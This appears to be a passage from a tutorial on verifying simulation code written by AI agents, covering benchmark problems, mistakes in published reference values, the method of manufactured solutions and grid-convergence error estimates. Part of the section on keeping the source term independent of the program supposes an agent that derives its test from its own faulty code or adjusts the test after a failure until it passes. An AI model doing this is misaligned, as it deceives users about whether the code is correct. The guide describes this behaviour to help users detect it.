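A uniform heat source is a much better test. With f = 8 and k = 1, the solution is u = 4x(1 − x), which is 1 in the middle. The error of the difference formula depends only on the fourth and higher derivatives of u, which are all zero here. The correct code therefore gives 1.0000 even on a coarse grid, and the faulty code gives 0.9901. Because the formula is exact for this problem, the user doesn't have to decide how much error to tolerate, but the test also cannot show how the error shrinks on finer grids.

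Symmetric problems can also leave part of a program untested. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SciCode, a benchmark of research-level programming problems. One test required six vectors from the Lanczos method, which builds a sequence of vectors from a matrix and a starting vector. The matrix and the starting vector were both symmetric under reflection, which confined the sequence to a four-dimensional space, so the procedure had to break down before it reached the sixth vector. With an asymmetric starting vector, the same test covered the full run.

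The rod's sine-shaped source is also symmetric, so a program that applied the source values in reverse order would pass every test so far. A source of f = 6x would reveal the error. The solution is then u = x − x³, which the correct code also reproduces exactly on any grid.

### One grid can favour the wrong code

For the original source, π² sin(πx), the exact temperature in the middle is 1. On a grid of 10 intervals, the correct code gives 1.0083 and the faulty code gives 0.9983. With the specified tolerance of 0.005, a test on this grid alone would reject the correct code and accept the faulty one.

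The coarse grid raises the temperature by 0.83% and the wrong conductivity lowers it by 0.99%, so the two errors nearly cancel in the faulty code. With 20 intervals, the correct code gives 1.0021 and the faulty code gives 0.9921, so the correct code is now closer to the exact answer. Running a code on successively finer grids separates the two errors, because only the grid error shrinks.

Roy ranks this kind of test, which checks whether a measured error is small enough, only one step above expert judgement. The test is riskier still when an agent does the work. If the agent tried several versions on one coarse grid and kept the one closest to the known answer, it would choose the faulty code here.

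### Three benchmark problems

Where no exact solution is available, engineers use benchmark problems with agreed answers. NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, began publishing structural benchmarks decades ago. Its elliptic membrane problem, LE1, models a flat plate bounded by two ellipses. The inner ellipse has half-widths of 2 metres along x and 1 metre along y, and the outer one has half-widths of 3.25 and 2.75 metres. A tension of 10 megapascals (MPa) pulls outward on the outer edge. The plate and its load are symmetric, so the program needs to model only a quarter of the plate.

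The test compares the stress in the y direction at the point where the inner edge meets the x-axis with the agreed value of 92.7 MPa. Autodesk's *Static stress 01* reports 92.83 MPa from a commercial program, which is 0.14% higher. Altair's *OS-V* verification problem repeats the test with several types of element on coarse and fine meshes, which shows whether agreement depends on a particular element type or mesh.

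A balance of forces gives a second check. The total pull on the quarter plate in the y direction is 10 MPa times 3.25 metres, per metre of thickness. The cut along the x-axis is 1.25 metres wide and has to carry all of that pull, so the average stress across it must be 26 MPa. The user can ask for this average as well as the stress at the single point.

The Sod shock tube is a standard test for gas flow, and it does have an exact solution. A tube contains still gas, with a pressure and density of 1 on the left and a pressure of 0.1 and density of 0.125 on the right. When the simulation starts, a shock wave moves to the right and an expansion wave to the left. Angus and Ludwig (2025), in *Euler equations and the Sod shock tube problem*, derive the pressure P between the two waves by calculating the gas velocity from each side and setting the results equal. For Sod's values, their equation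 reduces to

√35 (1 − P^(1/7)) = (P − 0.1) √(20 / (3P + 0.05))

The solution is P = 0.3031, and the velocity is 0.9275. A user who could not derive this equation can still put a pressure into it and see whether the two sides match.

Angus and Ludwig use a finite-volume method, which divides the tube into cells and calculates the flows between them. Whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so the method conserves mass, momentum and energy to machine precision. Conservation is therefore a weak test of such a code. If the program used γ = 5/3, the value for a gas of single atoms, instead of the 1.4 that Sod's problem specifies, the total energy would stay just as constant but would be wrong. For a tube of length 1 with the gases meeting in the middle, it would be 0.825 instead of 1.375.

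Total momentum should grow in this problem rather than stay constant, because the pressure is 0.9 higher at the left end than at the right. It must rise from zero to 0.18 by time 0.2.

The third example is the lid-driven cavity, a square box of fluid whose lid slides sideways at constant speed and sets the fluid circulating. The flow depends on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects in the fluid. Developers of most codes compare the computed velocities along the two centre lines with a table that Ghia, Ghia and Shin published in 1982. NETL's *FLD03*, from the manual of a US national laboratory's flow program, does this for Reynolds numbers of 100, 400, 1000 and 3200 on a grid of 128 by 128 cells.

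Ghia's table is itself the output of a simulation. For one point near a wall at a Reynolds number of 1000, a page from the University of Bonn lists Ghia's velocity of 0.27485 beside 0.280706 from a later, more accurate calculation by Botella and Peyret. The later value is 2% higher, so a solver that matched Ghia's to four digits there would be less accurate than one that gave a velocity 2% above it.

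K-Dense's *Lid-Driven Cavity CFD Benchmark*, a company's account of a solver that its AI system wrote from scratch, reports a largest mismatch of 0.0137 with Ghia's table at Reynolds numbers of 100 and 1000. At the point in the Bonn table, error in Ghia's table could account for about 0.006 of any mismatch. K-Dense also ran a refinement study and found the expected second-order convergence, which is better evidence that the solver is correct than the mismatch alone.

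A benchmark tests only the features it uses. The cavity benchmark, for instance, involves no heat or compressible gas. Ian Symington of NAFEMS recommends simple benchmark models that isolate the features the user needs. He warns that even for a well-tested commercial program, nobody can guarantee that a particular user's case has been tested.

### Comparison with a reference code

A reference code has a considerable advantage over an exact solution because it can often run the user's actual problem, with all its complications, but the result is harder to interpret. The documentation of Nalu, a program for fluid flow, does not classify benchmark and code-to-code comparisons as rigorous verification, because the other solutions contain errors of their own, for example from a coarse grid or an iteration that stopped too early. Any difference from an exact solution is the new code's error, but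 a difference between two codes shows only how far their errors differ, so two codes with the same error agree perfectly.

The tolerance also limits what the comparison can detect. On a fine grid, the faulty rod code's result is 0.99% too low, so it would pass a test that required only one percent agreement, the level found between Mishra-Sharma's solver and CLASS.

The comparison is more sensitive if the reference uses the same method on the same grid, because most of the discretisation error is common to both codes and cancels. On 10 intervals, the correct and faulty rod codes then differ by almost exactly the 1% that comes from the conductivity. If the methods differ, both codes need grids fine enough to make their discretisation errors small. Using many inputs, as Ludwig and colleagues do, helps in either case. None of these steps will reveal a mistake that the agent learned from the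 reference code's published source.

### Problems that the model already knows

The famous benchmarks probably appear many times in AI models' training data. Ludwig and colleagues raise this concern about developers' published tests, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raises it about physics benchmarks built from public exercises. Public code and lecture notes contain many solvers for the cavity and the shock tube, so a model may reproduce one with little change. The code then does well on the benchmark, but this is weaker evidence of how it will do on the less familiar problem the user cares about.

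Hu and colleagues saw models make errors by substituting familiar equations for the ones they were given. One SciCode problem explicitly specified an unusual weak form of an equation, but GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced it with the textbook version. They used the specified form when the problem's background text repeated the equations at the point where the models had to program them.

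The remedy is to change the parameters. If the pressure on the left of the shock tube is 2 instead of 1, the general form of Angus and Ludwig's equation gives a middle pressure of about 0.516. A user can find this value by trial and error in a spreadsheet, and it is much less likely to be in a model's training data. For the elliptic membrane, a load of 7 MPa must give a stress of 64.9 MPa, because the stress is proportional to the load. This second test is weaker, since a program that scaled a memorized answer would pass it.

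### When the reference answer is wrong

Published answers contain mistakes too. Angus and Ludwig print the middle pressure of the shock tube as 0.30310. With that value, the two sides of the equation come to 0.92752 and 0.92736, while 0.30313 gives 0.92745 on both. The error is only 0.01%, but a test with a tolerance tighter than that could reject a correct solver.

Other slips are larger. One page of online solver documentation, *NAFEMS LE1 — elliptic membrane (plane stress)*, gives the load as 1 MPa and the stress as 92.7 MPa. Another page of the same documentation, *NAFEMS LE1 — elliptic membrane under outward pressure*, gives the load as 10 MPa. Stress is proportional to load, so at most one of these loads can produce a stress of 92.7 MPa. Seamplex, which takes the reference value from the original NAFEMS book, also gives 10 MPa. A user who relied on the first page would conclude that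 a correct program was wrong by a factor of ten.

Even the cavity table has a suspicious entry. In the fluid dynamics forum thread *Lid-driven cavity flow Re400*, Pål asked about Ghia's vertical velocity of −0.23827 at x = 0.9063, which looked far out of line in a plot. A later solution by Marchi and colleagues has −0.449 at x = 0.875 and −0.270 at x = 0.9375. Ghia's value should lie between these two but does not.

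Hu and colleagues counted 262 defects in 64 problems from the SciCode benchmark, including 33 wrong reference answers, which are used to test programs. One reference answer had a sign error in a formula for rotations. A physical check that can also be used on programs exposed the error, because a rotation matrix of this kind must be unitary, meaning that it preserves lengths, and the reference matrix was not. After Hu and colleagues corrected the benchmark, the success rates of twelve models on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%.

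In a study published in September 2026, Ansari and colleagues had physicists review six physics benchmarks. The reviewers traced 308 errors and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. These proportions don't apply to physics questions in general, because for four of the benchmarks the reviewers looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every answer from the model. In one of those four, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they excluded 86 of 202 questions as flawed.

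Many of these flaws were unstated conventions. One question, about the energy of a system of quantum spins, did not specify which of two standard definitions of the spin operators it used, and the two definitions give answers that differ by a factor of four. Hu and colleagues also found more unspecified conventions than any other kind of defect.

A mismatch with a published number does not prove that the code is wrong, and an agent that says the reference is wrong may be right. Errors are probably more common in recent question sets written to be difficult for AI than in engineering benchmarks that many programs have solved over decades. When an agent disputes a reference, the user should ask for evidence that does not come from the disputed code, such as a second publication, a scaling argument or a substitution into the original equation. Without such evidence, the user should count the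 mismatch against the code.

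## Testing the code with manufactured solutions

Complicated equations have few known exact solutions, and the famous ones probably appear in AI models' training data. The method of manufactured solutions avoids both problems by starting from the answer. The tester picks a function, works out which source term would make it an exact solution of the intended equations, and runs the code with that source term. The tester can always invent a new function that nobody has published.

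Roache and Steinberg proposed the method in 1984. In *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, Roache (2019) recalls that they first applied it to about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that computer-algebra software had generated and that nobody could have checked by reading. The program being tested receives only the source term and the boundary and initial conditions, so it has to solve the equations to get the answer back. Acceptance was slow, partly because the method sounds circular, as if the tester were giving the program the answer.

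### Six steps

Roy divides the procedure into six steps:

1. Choose the equations. For the rod, they come from the specification.
2. Choose the manufactured solution.
3. Put the solution into the equations and work out the source term that makes it exact.
4. Run the code with this source on several grids.
5. Calculate the error on each grid, either as the largest difference from the manufactured solution at any point or as a root-mean-square average over all points.
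6. Calculate the observed order of accuracy and compare it with the formal order.

The tester also gets the boundary and initial conditions from the manufactured solution, by evaluating it at the edges of the domain and at the start time.

The formula for the observed order, p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln r, follows from how the error depends on the grid spacing h. On a fine enough grid, the error is close to C hᵖ, where C is a constant. Dividing the coarse-grid error E₂ by the fine-grid error E₁ cancels C and leaves rᵖ, where r is the ratio of the coarse spacing to the fine spacing. Taking logarithms then gives p.

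Roy's worked example is the flow of a frictionless gas. Two separate programs, Premo and Wind, solved the same manufactured problem on five grids, from 9 by 9 points to 129 by 129, with the spacing halved each time. Both use second-order methods and had an observed order of about two, so Roy counts both as verified for the options the test used.

A correct program can fail this test for reasons unrelated to its equations. Many solvers refine an approximate answer repeatedly, and stopping too early leaves an error that a finer grid does not reduce. Roy recommends keeping this error, and the rounding error, at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. Roache warns that the default stopping rules in commercial fluid-flow programs are often far too loose, and advises testers to change the rule and see whether the observed order changes. A user can ask an agent to run this check without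 knowing how the solver works.

Two grids are enough to calculate the order of accuracy, but not always enough to draw a conclusion from it. *A Jacobian-free Newton-Krylov method for high-order cell-centred finite volume solid mechanics* (2026) reports tests with manufactured solutions in which the order for the displacement of a loaded solid started near three and fell to two as the grid became finer. Stopping after the first two grids would have given the wrong order. Three grids are a sensible minimum, and a fourth is worth running if the order is still changing.

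The theory can also be wrong. Roache describes tests of a program for radiation transport. Earlier one-dimensional analysis had led the tester to expect third-order convergence everywhere, but some measures of the error converged only at second order. A user who cannot do the analysis cannot tell such a case from a coding mistake. The easiest solution is to have the agent use a standard method whose formal order is given in textbooks.

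### Choosing the solution

Roy recommends smooth functions built from sines, cosines and exponentials, because they reveal the formal order of accuracy even on fairly coarse grids. None of the derivatives in the equations should be zero everywhere, which is easy to get wrong in more than one dimension. Roache points out that if the solution is a function of x plus a function of y, its mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is zero everywhere, however complicated the two functions are, so the test does not check any term that contains it.

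The terms of the equation should also be roughly the same size, or mistakes in a small one may be hard to notice. Roache considers a factor of ten between terms acceptable. The program must be able to handle the manufactured values. For example, a gas-flow program takes the square root of the temperature to find the speed of sound, so the manufactured temperature has to stay positive.

The solution does not have to be realistic, which helps a user who does not know what a realistic one would look like. The code carries out the same arithmetic whether or not a rod could have such a temperature, and one of Roache's examples, sin(t)eˣ, resembles no particular physical flow. Realistic solutions are often worse for testing the code, because they make some terms in the equations tiny.

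### The rod on three grids

The rod's original problem is already a manufactured one, since its source, π² sin(πx), makes sin(πx) the exact solution. The table gives the error in the middle of the rod, where it is largest.

| Intervals | Correct code: error | Observed order | Faulty code: error | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00827 | – | 0.00172 | – |
| 20 | 0.00206 | 2.01 | 0.00786 | −2.19 |
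| 40 | 0.00051 | 2.00 | 0.00939 | −0.26 |

The correct code's error falls to a quarter each time the spacing halves. The faulty code starts with the smaller error, but its error grows as the grid becomes finer and levels off at 0.0099, the difference between 1 and 1/1.01. Its order is negative because the error is increasing, and it approaches zero on still finer grids.

The test does not require choosing an error tolerance. The fault had passed the checks of bounds and symmetry, but refining the grid reveals it because the error stops falling. A fault of 0.01% would also eventually stop the error from falling, but only on finer grids, where the discretisation error is small enough not to mask it.

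### When the conductivity varies

The equation −k u″ = f holds only if the conductivity is the same everywhere. If k changes along the rod, the equation is

−(k u′)′ = f, or written out, −k u″ − k′u′ = f

where u′ and k′ are the rates at which the temperature and the conductivity change with x. Suppose the user now asks the agent to extend the program to such rods. An easy mistake is to keep the old formula and replace the single number k with its value at each grid point:

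−k(xᵢ) (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁) / h² = f(xᵢ)

This omits the term in k′. When the conductivity k is constant, k′ is zero and the program is correct, so it passes every test above that uses a constant k, including the exact solutions and the refinement study.

A manufactured solution can bring the missing term into play. Take k = 1 + x/2 and keep u = sin(πx). Then k′ = 1/2, u′ = π cos(πx) and u″ = −π² sin(πx), and substituting these gives the source:

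f = (1 + x/2) π² sin(πx) − (π/2) cos(πx)

The first part is at most about eight times the second, which is within Roache's limit. A correct program can calculate the heat flow between neighbouring points with the conductivity halfway between them:

[kᵢ₋½ (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁) − kᵢ₊½ (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ)] / h² = f(xᵢ)

The errors in this table are the largest at any grid point.

| Intervals | Correct code: error | Observed order | Code without the k′ term: error | Observed order |
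|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00824 | – | 0.0283 | – |
| 20 | 0.00205 | 2.01 | 0.0319 | −0.17 |
| 40 | 0.00051 | 2.00 | 0.0332 | −0.06 |

The incomplete program settles on a temperature profile that is wrong by up to 0.034. In the middle of the rod, the error is only 0.0014 with 10 intervals and 0.00495 with 20, both within the specified tolerance of 0.005, so a check there would reveal the mistake only with 40 intervals. Omitting the k′ term makes the computed temperature too low on the left and too high on the right, and the two effects largely cancel in the middle.

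The new source is asymmetric, so this test, like the earlier one with f = 6x, would also detect code that applies the source values in reverse order.

Groundwater seeping through uneven soil obeys an equation of the same form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) tested a solver for this equation with manufactured solutions and measured an order of accuracy of 2.00. The test was part of an audit of programs meant as training examples for AI models.

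### A blind test with planted mistakes

Kambiz Salari and Patrick Knupp investigated which mistakes the method exposes in practice. Their Sandia National Laboratories report, *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), includes a blind test on a full-scale program that could simulate compressible and incompressible fluid flows that change over time. Salari had written and verified the program. Knupp then planted mistakes in it, and Salari tested the altered versions.

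Of the 21 cases, one was a placebo, an unaltered program, and several had faults outside the solution procedure, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the output. According to Roache, the tests exposed all ten coding mistakes that would have affected accuracy, along with several less serious ones.

The method missed several mistakes, which Roache says was expected because they did not change the order of convergence. A typical mistake of this kind is an error in the routine that improves the answer step by step, which makes the program take more steps to reach the same answer. The method cannot detect such a mistake because it compares only the final answers with the manufactured solution.

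Ten out of ten is a strong result, though from a small sample and a single program. The tester was also unusually well qualified. Salari knew the program's formal order, how to choose a solution that used all its terms, and when the solver had run long enough, and the report says that the procedure takes some creativity and skill. Someone who cannot derive the equations would probably set up weaker tests. Reading the result takes much less skill, since the user needs only the errors on successive grids to see that something is wrong. Finding the mistake is harder, but the user can give that job back to the agent.

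Knupp planted mistakes that a human expert could think of, and a language model may make others. The test can catch these too if they affect the answer, whatever their cause.

### Boundary conditions

Because sin(πx) is zero at both ends of the rod, a program that ignored the requested end temperatures and always used zero would pass. Using u = 1 + x + sin(πx) instead catches this error, because the end temperatures are then 1 and 2. For k = 1 + x/2, this change just subtracts 1/2 from the source.

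Roache stresses that the same manufactured solution can test several types of boundary condition. For example, the tester can prescribe either the temperature at the right-hand end or its slope, u′(1), which fixes the heat flow. Both choices must lead to the same solution, but they use different parts of the program.

The rule against vanishing derivatives also applies here. Suppose the program is meant to be second-order, but it calculates the slope at the right-hand end from the last two grid points, using the first-order formula (u_N − u_{N−1})/h. The formula's leading error is proportional to u″ at that end, which is zero for u = sin(πx). With k = 1, the error at the right-hand end is 0.0259 on 10 intervals and 0.0065 on 20, so the observed order is 2.00 and the test doesn't reveal the first-order formula. With u = eˣ, whose derivatives are never zero, the errors are 0.132 and 0.067,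 and the observed order is 0.98.

According to Roache, analysts new to the method often doubt that it can detect subtle mistakes, and those who remain critical after seeing examples usually complain that it is too sensitive. For example, a first-order formula at a single boundary point may barely change the size of the error, but it eventually reduces the convergence of the whole solution to first order.

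Some programs hard-code their boundary conditions, such as zero velocity at every wall. Roache recommends choosing a solution that is zero at those walls, which avoids altering the program. A user who is having a program written from scratch can require it to accept any source term, initial conditions and boundary values. The tests must then run the same program as the real simulation, because if the agent writes a separate copy for testing, a pass is no evidence that the original is correct.

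### Shocks and sudden changes in material

The method works best for smooth solutions. In 2004 Roy described its use with shock waves and boundaries between materials as an open research question. By 2019 Roache had listed several approaches, but none is as simple as using the method on smooth solutions.

Programs with a formal order of two usually converge at first order where the solution jumps. An observed order of one therefore does not prove there is a mistake, which makes the test less conclusive. Many gas-flow programs also store averages over a cell instead of values at a point. The two can differ considerably near a jump, so the tester has to carefully average the manufactured solution and its source in the same way.

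The simplest approach in Roache's list is to check the treatment of shocks on a problem with a known shock, such as Sod's tube, and everything else with a smooth manufactured solution. This assumes that the parts of the program do not interfere with each other. Roache acknowledges that the tester needs some knowledge of the program's structure to justify the assumption, and that it makes the result harder to defend to others. A user without this knowledge can still run both tests but should put less weight on their combined result.

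A rod made of two metals raises the same problem, because its conductivity jumps at the joint. According to Roache, a verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) includes a manufactured heat-conduction problem with such a jump, so the user does not have to invent one.

### What a pass leaves open

A program that correctly solves the wrong equations will pass, and only validation can reveal the mistake.

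Passing a test is evidence only about the options that the test used. A program might offer three ways of stepping through time and four kinds of boundary condition, and a mistake in one won't show up in a test that uses another. Roache argues that a general manufactured solution reduces the work, and gives the example of a program with 100 combinations of options that have to be tested separately. Testing each combination on ten simplified textbook problems would take 1,000 refinement studies, while testing each on a single manufactured solution that uses every term would take 100. Someone with only one simulation to run needs to test only the combination it uses.

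The manufactured test also doesn't check the input to the actual run. It catches the number 1.01 if it is inside the rod program, but if the agent typed 1.01 into the settings for the real rod, the test will still pass because it uses its own settings. It would also have missed the FRESCO error, which was in an input file. Comparing the input with the specification is still the way to catch such errors.

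Roy adds that the method generally does not reveal mistakes that only make a program slow or likely to crash. Refining the grid also does not test approximations unrelated to the grid. For example, a simulation of air around a wing can only include air up to some distance from the wing, and if that distance is too short, the error remains however fine the grid is. Roache recommends varying the distance to see how much the result changes.

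Finally, the effects of some mistakes shrink as fast as the discretisation error, so they leave the order unchanged. Suppose a program multiplies the conductivity by 1 + h² instead of by 1.01. On 10 intervals, h² is 0.01, so its temperatures match the faulty code's. Refining the grid reduces its midpoint error from 0.0017 to 0.0004 and then to 0.0001, with an observed order close to two. The program's answers approach the right ones despite the mistake, and a refinement study of the real problem, where no exact answer exists, would include the mistake's effect in the estimated error.

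Within these limits, Roache thinks code verification can be completed. Once a program has passed a test that uses every term, trying it on simpler problems adds almost nothing to the verification, though it is good practice for the user. But this applies only to the version tested. Agents revise their work freely, so the user should have the test repeated after any change to the solver. Some established programs keep manufactured tests for this purpose. *Method of Manufactured Solutions* describes those for PyLith, an open-source program that simulates deformation of the Earth's crust. But Roache cites a 2015 reassessment by Roy, which concluded that users generally cannot assume a commercial, open-source or government code has been verified.

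### Getting the source term without calculus

Users who cannot derive the equations may be unable to derive the source term either, and even experts find this step laborious. Roache reports that William Rider, an experienced reviewer, criticised source terms as difficult, error-prone and in need of extensive debugging. Roache accepts that they are a burden but replies that computer-algebra software does most of the derivation and can write the source term as program code that nobody needs to read.

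For the rod with varying conductivity, one line is enough in SymPy, a free computer-algebra package for the Python language:

`-diff((1 + x/2)*diff(sin(pi*x), x), x)`

Here `diff(..., x)` means the rate of change with x. The line is −(k u′)′ from the specification, with the chosen k and u filled in. Because SymPy does the calculus, a user who could not work out the result can still compare the line with the specification symbol by symbol, and it matters little who typed it.

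The user can then check the result with ordinary arithmetic. At x = 0.5, the formula for f gives 1.25π², or 12.337. A formula without the k′ term would give the same value, because cos(πx) is zero there, so a second point is needed. At x = 0.25, the full formula gives 6.7405, and without the k′ term it would give 7.851.

The user can decide between these two numbers by doing a heat balance on a short piece of the rod, from x = 0.245 to x = 0.255. The temperature rises to the right, so heat flows to the left. At the left end of the piece, the conductivity is 1.1225 and the slope is approximately (sin(0.25π) − sin(0.24π))/0.01 = 2.2560, so 2.5323 units of heat flow out. At the right end, the same calculation with a conductivity of 1.1275 gives 2.4649 units flowing in. The source must supply the difference, 0.0674, and dividing it by the length of 0.01 gives 6.74, which confirms the full formula.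 The check requires only a spreadsheet and the idea that energy is conserved.

Computer-algebra software can introduce its own errors. In a study by Bond and colleagues that Roache praises, the software wrote constants with too few digits, which spoiled the first round of tests. An error in the source term usually makes a correct program fail, which wastes time but does not create false confidence. False confidence can arise if the error matches one in the program.

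### Keeping the source independent of the program

A matching error is almost certain if someone derives the source from the program instead of the specification. Suppose an agent reads the faulty rod code, sees a conductivity of 1.01 and calculates the source for u = sin(πx) as 1.01π² sin(πx). The two factors of 1.01 cancel, so the faulty code produces the same errors as the correct code (0.00827, 0.00206 and 0.00051) and shows second-order convergence. The same happens with the program that lacks the k′ term if the source is (1 + x/2)π² sin(πx).

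Such a test shows only that the program solves whatever equation it contains. An agent might write one without meaning to deceive, for instance by importing the conductivity from the solver's file to avoid typing it twice. It might also adjust the source term after a failed test until the test passes. The user should therefore settle the source term before the first run and treat any later change to it as a change to the specification.

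The coding model should not choose the manufactured solution either. A model that omits the k′ term from the program may well propose a solution with constant conductivity, which would not test that term. Song and colleagues similarly criticize systems in which a model improves its code using its own critique, since the critique may rest on the same misunderstanding. Hamdi and colleagues ranked models on writing solvers and on testing them and got different orders, so skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

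An agent that has the exact solution can also adjust the program until it reproduces that solution, and sin(πx) is so common in teaching that a model would probably guess it without being told. The user can avoid most of this by waiting until the agent has finished the solver, then choosing a function with arbitrary numbers, such as u = 1 + 0.7x + sin(2.3x + 0.4). The program needs only the source, the conductivity and the end conditions, so the user can keep the formula for u in a spreadsheet, paste the computed temperatures beside it and calculate the errors there. A capable model could still recover u from such a simple source, but that would take extra work that the task doesn't require.

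### Agents that automate the procedure

Wan and colleagues describe an agent for computer-aided engineering that writes the symbolic code for manufactured solutions and their source terms, then runs the convergence studies, which saves a great deal of labour. But the same agent adapts the solver and prepares its test, so a misreading of the equations could affect both. The user would still have to compare the equation in the symbolic code with the specification.

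In *MOOSEnger*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) gave their agent for MOOSE ten manufactured problems with the source terms already worked out, and told it to use them as supplied. The agent, running Gemma 4 31B, wrote an input file for each problem. A second language model judged that all ten files described the requested problem, but only eight ran and stayed within the error limit. One failure was on a problem with no fixed temperature on any boundary. The file included the extra condition on the average that makes the solution unique, but the agent had configured it wrongly and the solver never converged. The other failure was on a fluid-flow problem, where the agent used function names in places where MOOSE accepts only numbers.

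The eight successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because Li and colleagues ran each file on a single grid and accepted a root-mean-square error of up to 0.1. Both faulty rod programs would pass that test, since their errors never exceed 0.034 at any point. The actual errors in the eight cases were smaller than the limit, between about 0.0001 and 0.023, but without a second grid nobody can tell how much of an error comes from the grid and how much from a mistake in the code. Li and colleagues plan to add refinement studies.

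*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written solvers, hides the manufactured solution from the agent and sets a much stricter error limit. In one example, the limit was one part in a million and the generated solver's error was 6.5 parts in a billion. At that limit, a program with a 1% mistake in the conductivity would fail on any grid fine enough for a correct program to pass. However, the benchmark bases its limits on the error of a baseline solver, which a person with a new problem may not have.

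In *GAV*, Li and Mou (2026) use the method to generate practice problems for coding agents. One part of their system learns from simulations or measurements what solutions in a given field typically look like, then generates new ones and calculates the matching sources and boundary conditions. Another part hides these solutions from the coding agent and reports only the size of its errors and the program's running time. Three existing agents working in this environment on a problem of fluid flowing around two obstacles developed programs with less than a tenth of their previous average error.

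Unlike Roache, Li and Mou want their manufactured solutions to be realistic, because their main aim is to make programs accurate under particular physical conditions rather than to expose mistakes. They can also steer the generator toward problems the current program solves badly, or perturb the solutions slightly to discourage the agent from fitting its program to patterns in the generator's output.

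Their mathematical guarantee, which limits how far the measured average error can be from the true one, holds only for a program chosen without using the test problems. The same caution applies to a single user with a spreadsheet. If the agent has been revising its program in response to the errors on one manufactured solution, the user should hold back a second one until the agent says the work is finished, then run it on three grids.

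## Estimating the error in the actual result

A manufactured solution shows whether a program can solve its equations, but not how large the error is on the real problem, where nobody knows the answer. Solution verification estimates that error, mostly by running the same problem on three or more grids and, if the system changes over time, with three or more time step sizes.

Roy separates three kinds of result. An error estimate is a single likely value, such as −5%. An error band is a range with a confidence level, such as 95% confidence that the error is within ±8%. An error bound guarantees that the error is within ±8%. Grid refinement gives estimates and bands, while bounds take more mathematics and are practical for fewer problems.

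### Three grids instead of an exact answer

Let f₁ be the quantity the user wants, computed on a fine grid with spacing h. Let f₂ and f₃ be its values on a medium and a coarse grid, with spacings rh and r²h. If the error on each grid is close to a constant C times the spacing to the power p, then

f₁ = f₀ + C hᵖ, f₂ = f₀ + C (rh)ᵖ, f₃ = f₀ + C (r²h)ᵖ

where f₀ is the value the code would approach on ever finer grids. There are three unknowns (f₀, C and p), so three runs are enough. Subtracting the equations in pairs removes f₀, and dividing one difference by the other removes C, which leaves the observed order:

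p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

The two finest grids then give an estimate of f₀:

f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1)

This is Richardson extrapolation, which Richardson used in 1910 to improve stresses in a masonry dam that he had calculated by hand.

According to Roy, the method assumes that the solution is smooth and that the grids are fine enough for the leading error term to dominate (the "asymptotic range"). The refinement factor must also be the same everywhere. An agent that just requests a "finer" mesh from a mesh generator may refine some regions more than others. The user can catch some of these cases by counting cells, because halving the spacing throughout a three-dimensional mesh multiplies the number of cells by eight.

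The difference between the results on two grids is, by itself, a poor guide to the error. In Roy's example, the two results differ by 5%. The estimated error is 0.71% if the method is third-order and the grid spacing is halved, but 9.1% if the method is first-order and the spacing is reduced by a factor of 1.5.

The same formulas work for time steps. Roy's scheme for the time-dependent heat equation has one error proportional to the time step and another proportional to the square of the grid spacing. Each time both are halved, the first error halves and the second falls to a quarter, so the observed order drifts from two toward one. Refining the grid and the time step separately is simpler. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, recommends calculating an error band for each and adding the two.

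### The grid convergence index

The true answer can lie on either side of the extrapolated value, so an estimate needs a safety margin. Roache proposed a standard one in 1994, in *Perspective*, and called it the grid convergence index (GCI):

GCI = Fₛ |f₂ − f₁| / (|f₁| (rᵖ − 1))

Here Fₛ is a safety factor. Roache wanted refinement studies to be reported uniformly, so the index converts any study to the equivalent halving of the grid spacing with a second-order method. In that case rᵖ − 1 is 3, so a safety factor of 3 makes the index equal to the plain percentage difference. Roache recommends a factor of 3 when the user has only two grids and must assume the order. With three grids, 1.25 is enough if the observed order matches the formal one.

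The NPARC Alliance works through an example using the pressure recovery of a supersonic aircraft's air inlet, which is the fraction of the flow's pressure that the inlet preserves. The three grids, from coarse to fine, give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order is 1.79, the extrapolated value is 0.97130 and the index is 0.10%.

The tutorial then checks whether the grids are in the asymptotic range by dividing the index for the two coarser grids by rᵖ times the index for the two finer ones. The ratio is 1.002, which the tutorial presents as confirmation. But because p is calculated from the same three results, this ratio always equals f₁/f₂. It will be close to 1 whenever the two finest results are close, even if the grids are far too coarse. Two more informative checks are comparing the observed order with the formal order and using the fit to predict the result on a fourth grid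 before running it.

*Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Phillips and Roy, 2014) tested such bands on about 1.6 million error estimates, nearly all from flow problems with exact solutions. Without a safety factor, the estimate was at least as large as the true error in 49.8% of cases, about what chance would give. Using two grids and a safety factor of 3 raised this to 95.2%. A three-grid rule, which uses a factor of 1.25 if the observed order is between 1.8 and 2.2 and a factor of 3 otherwise, reached 95.8%. These percentages apply only to programs that solve the intended equations.

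The choice of factor can determine whether the band contains the true value. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) computed the electrical impedance of an electrode used to treat heart tissue. The true value is 93.9503 ohms. On one family of meshes, the observed order was only 1.09, and the band with a factor of 1.25 missed the true value by 0.0004 ohms. The band with a factor of 3 contained it.

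Engineers still use the index routinely. For example, *Mixing of miscible liquids* (2026) uses it to estimate a numerical uncertainty of 2.39% in the power drawn by a stirrer.

### Rounding and unfinished iterations

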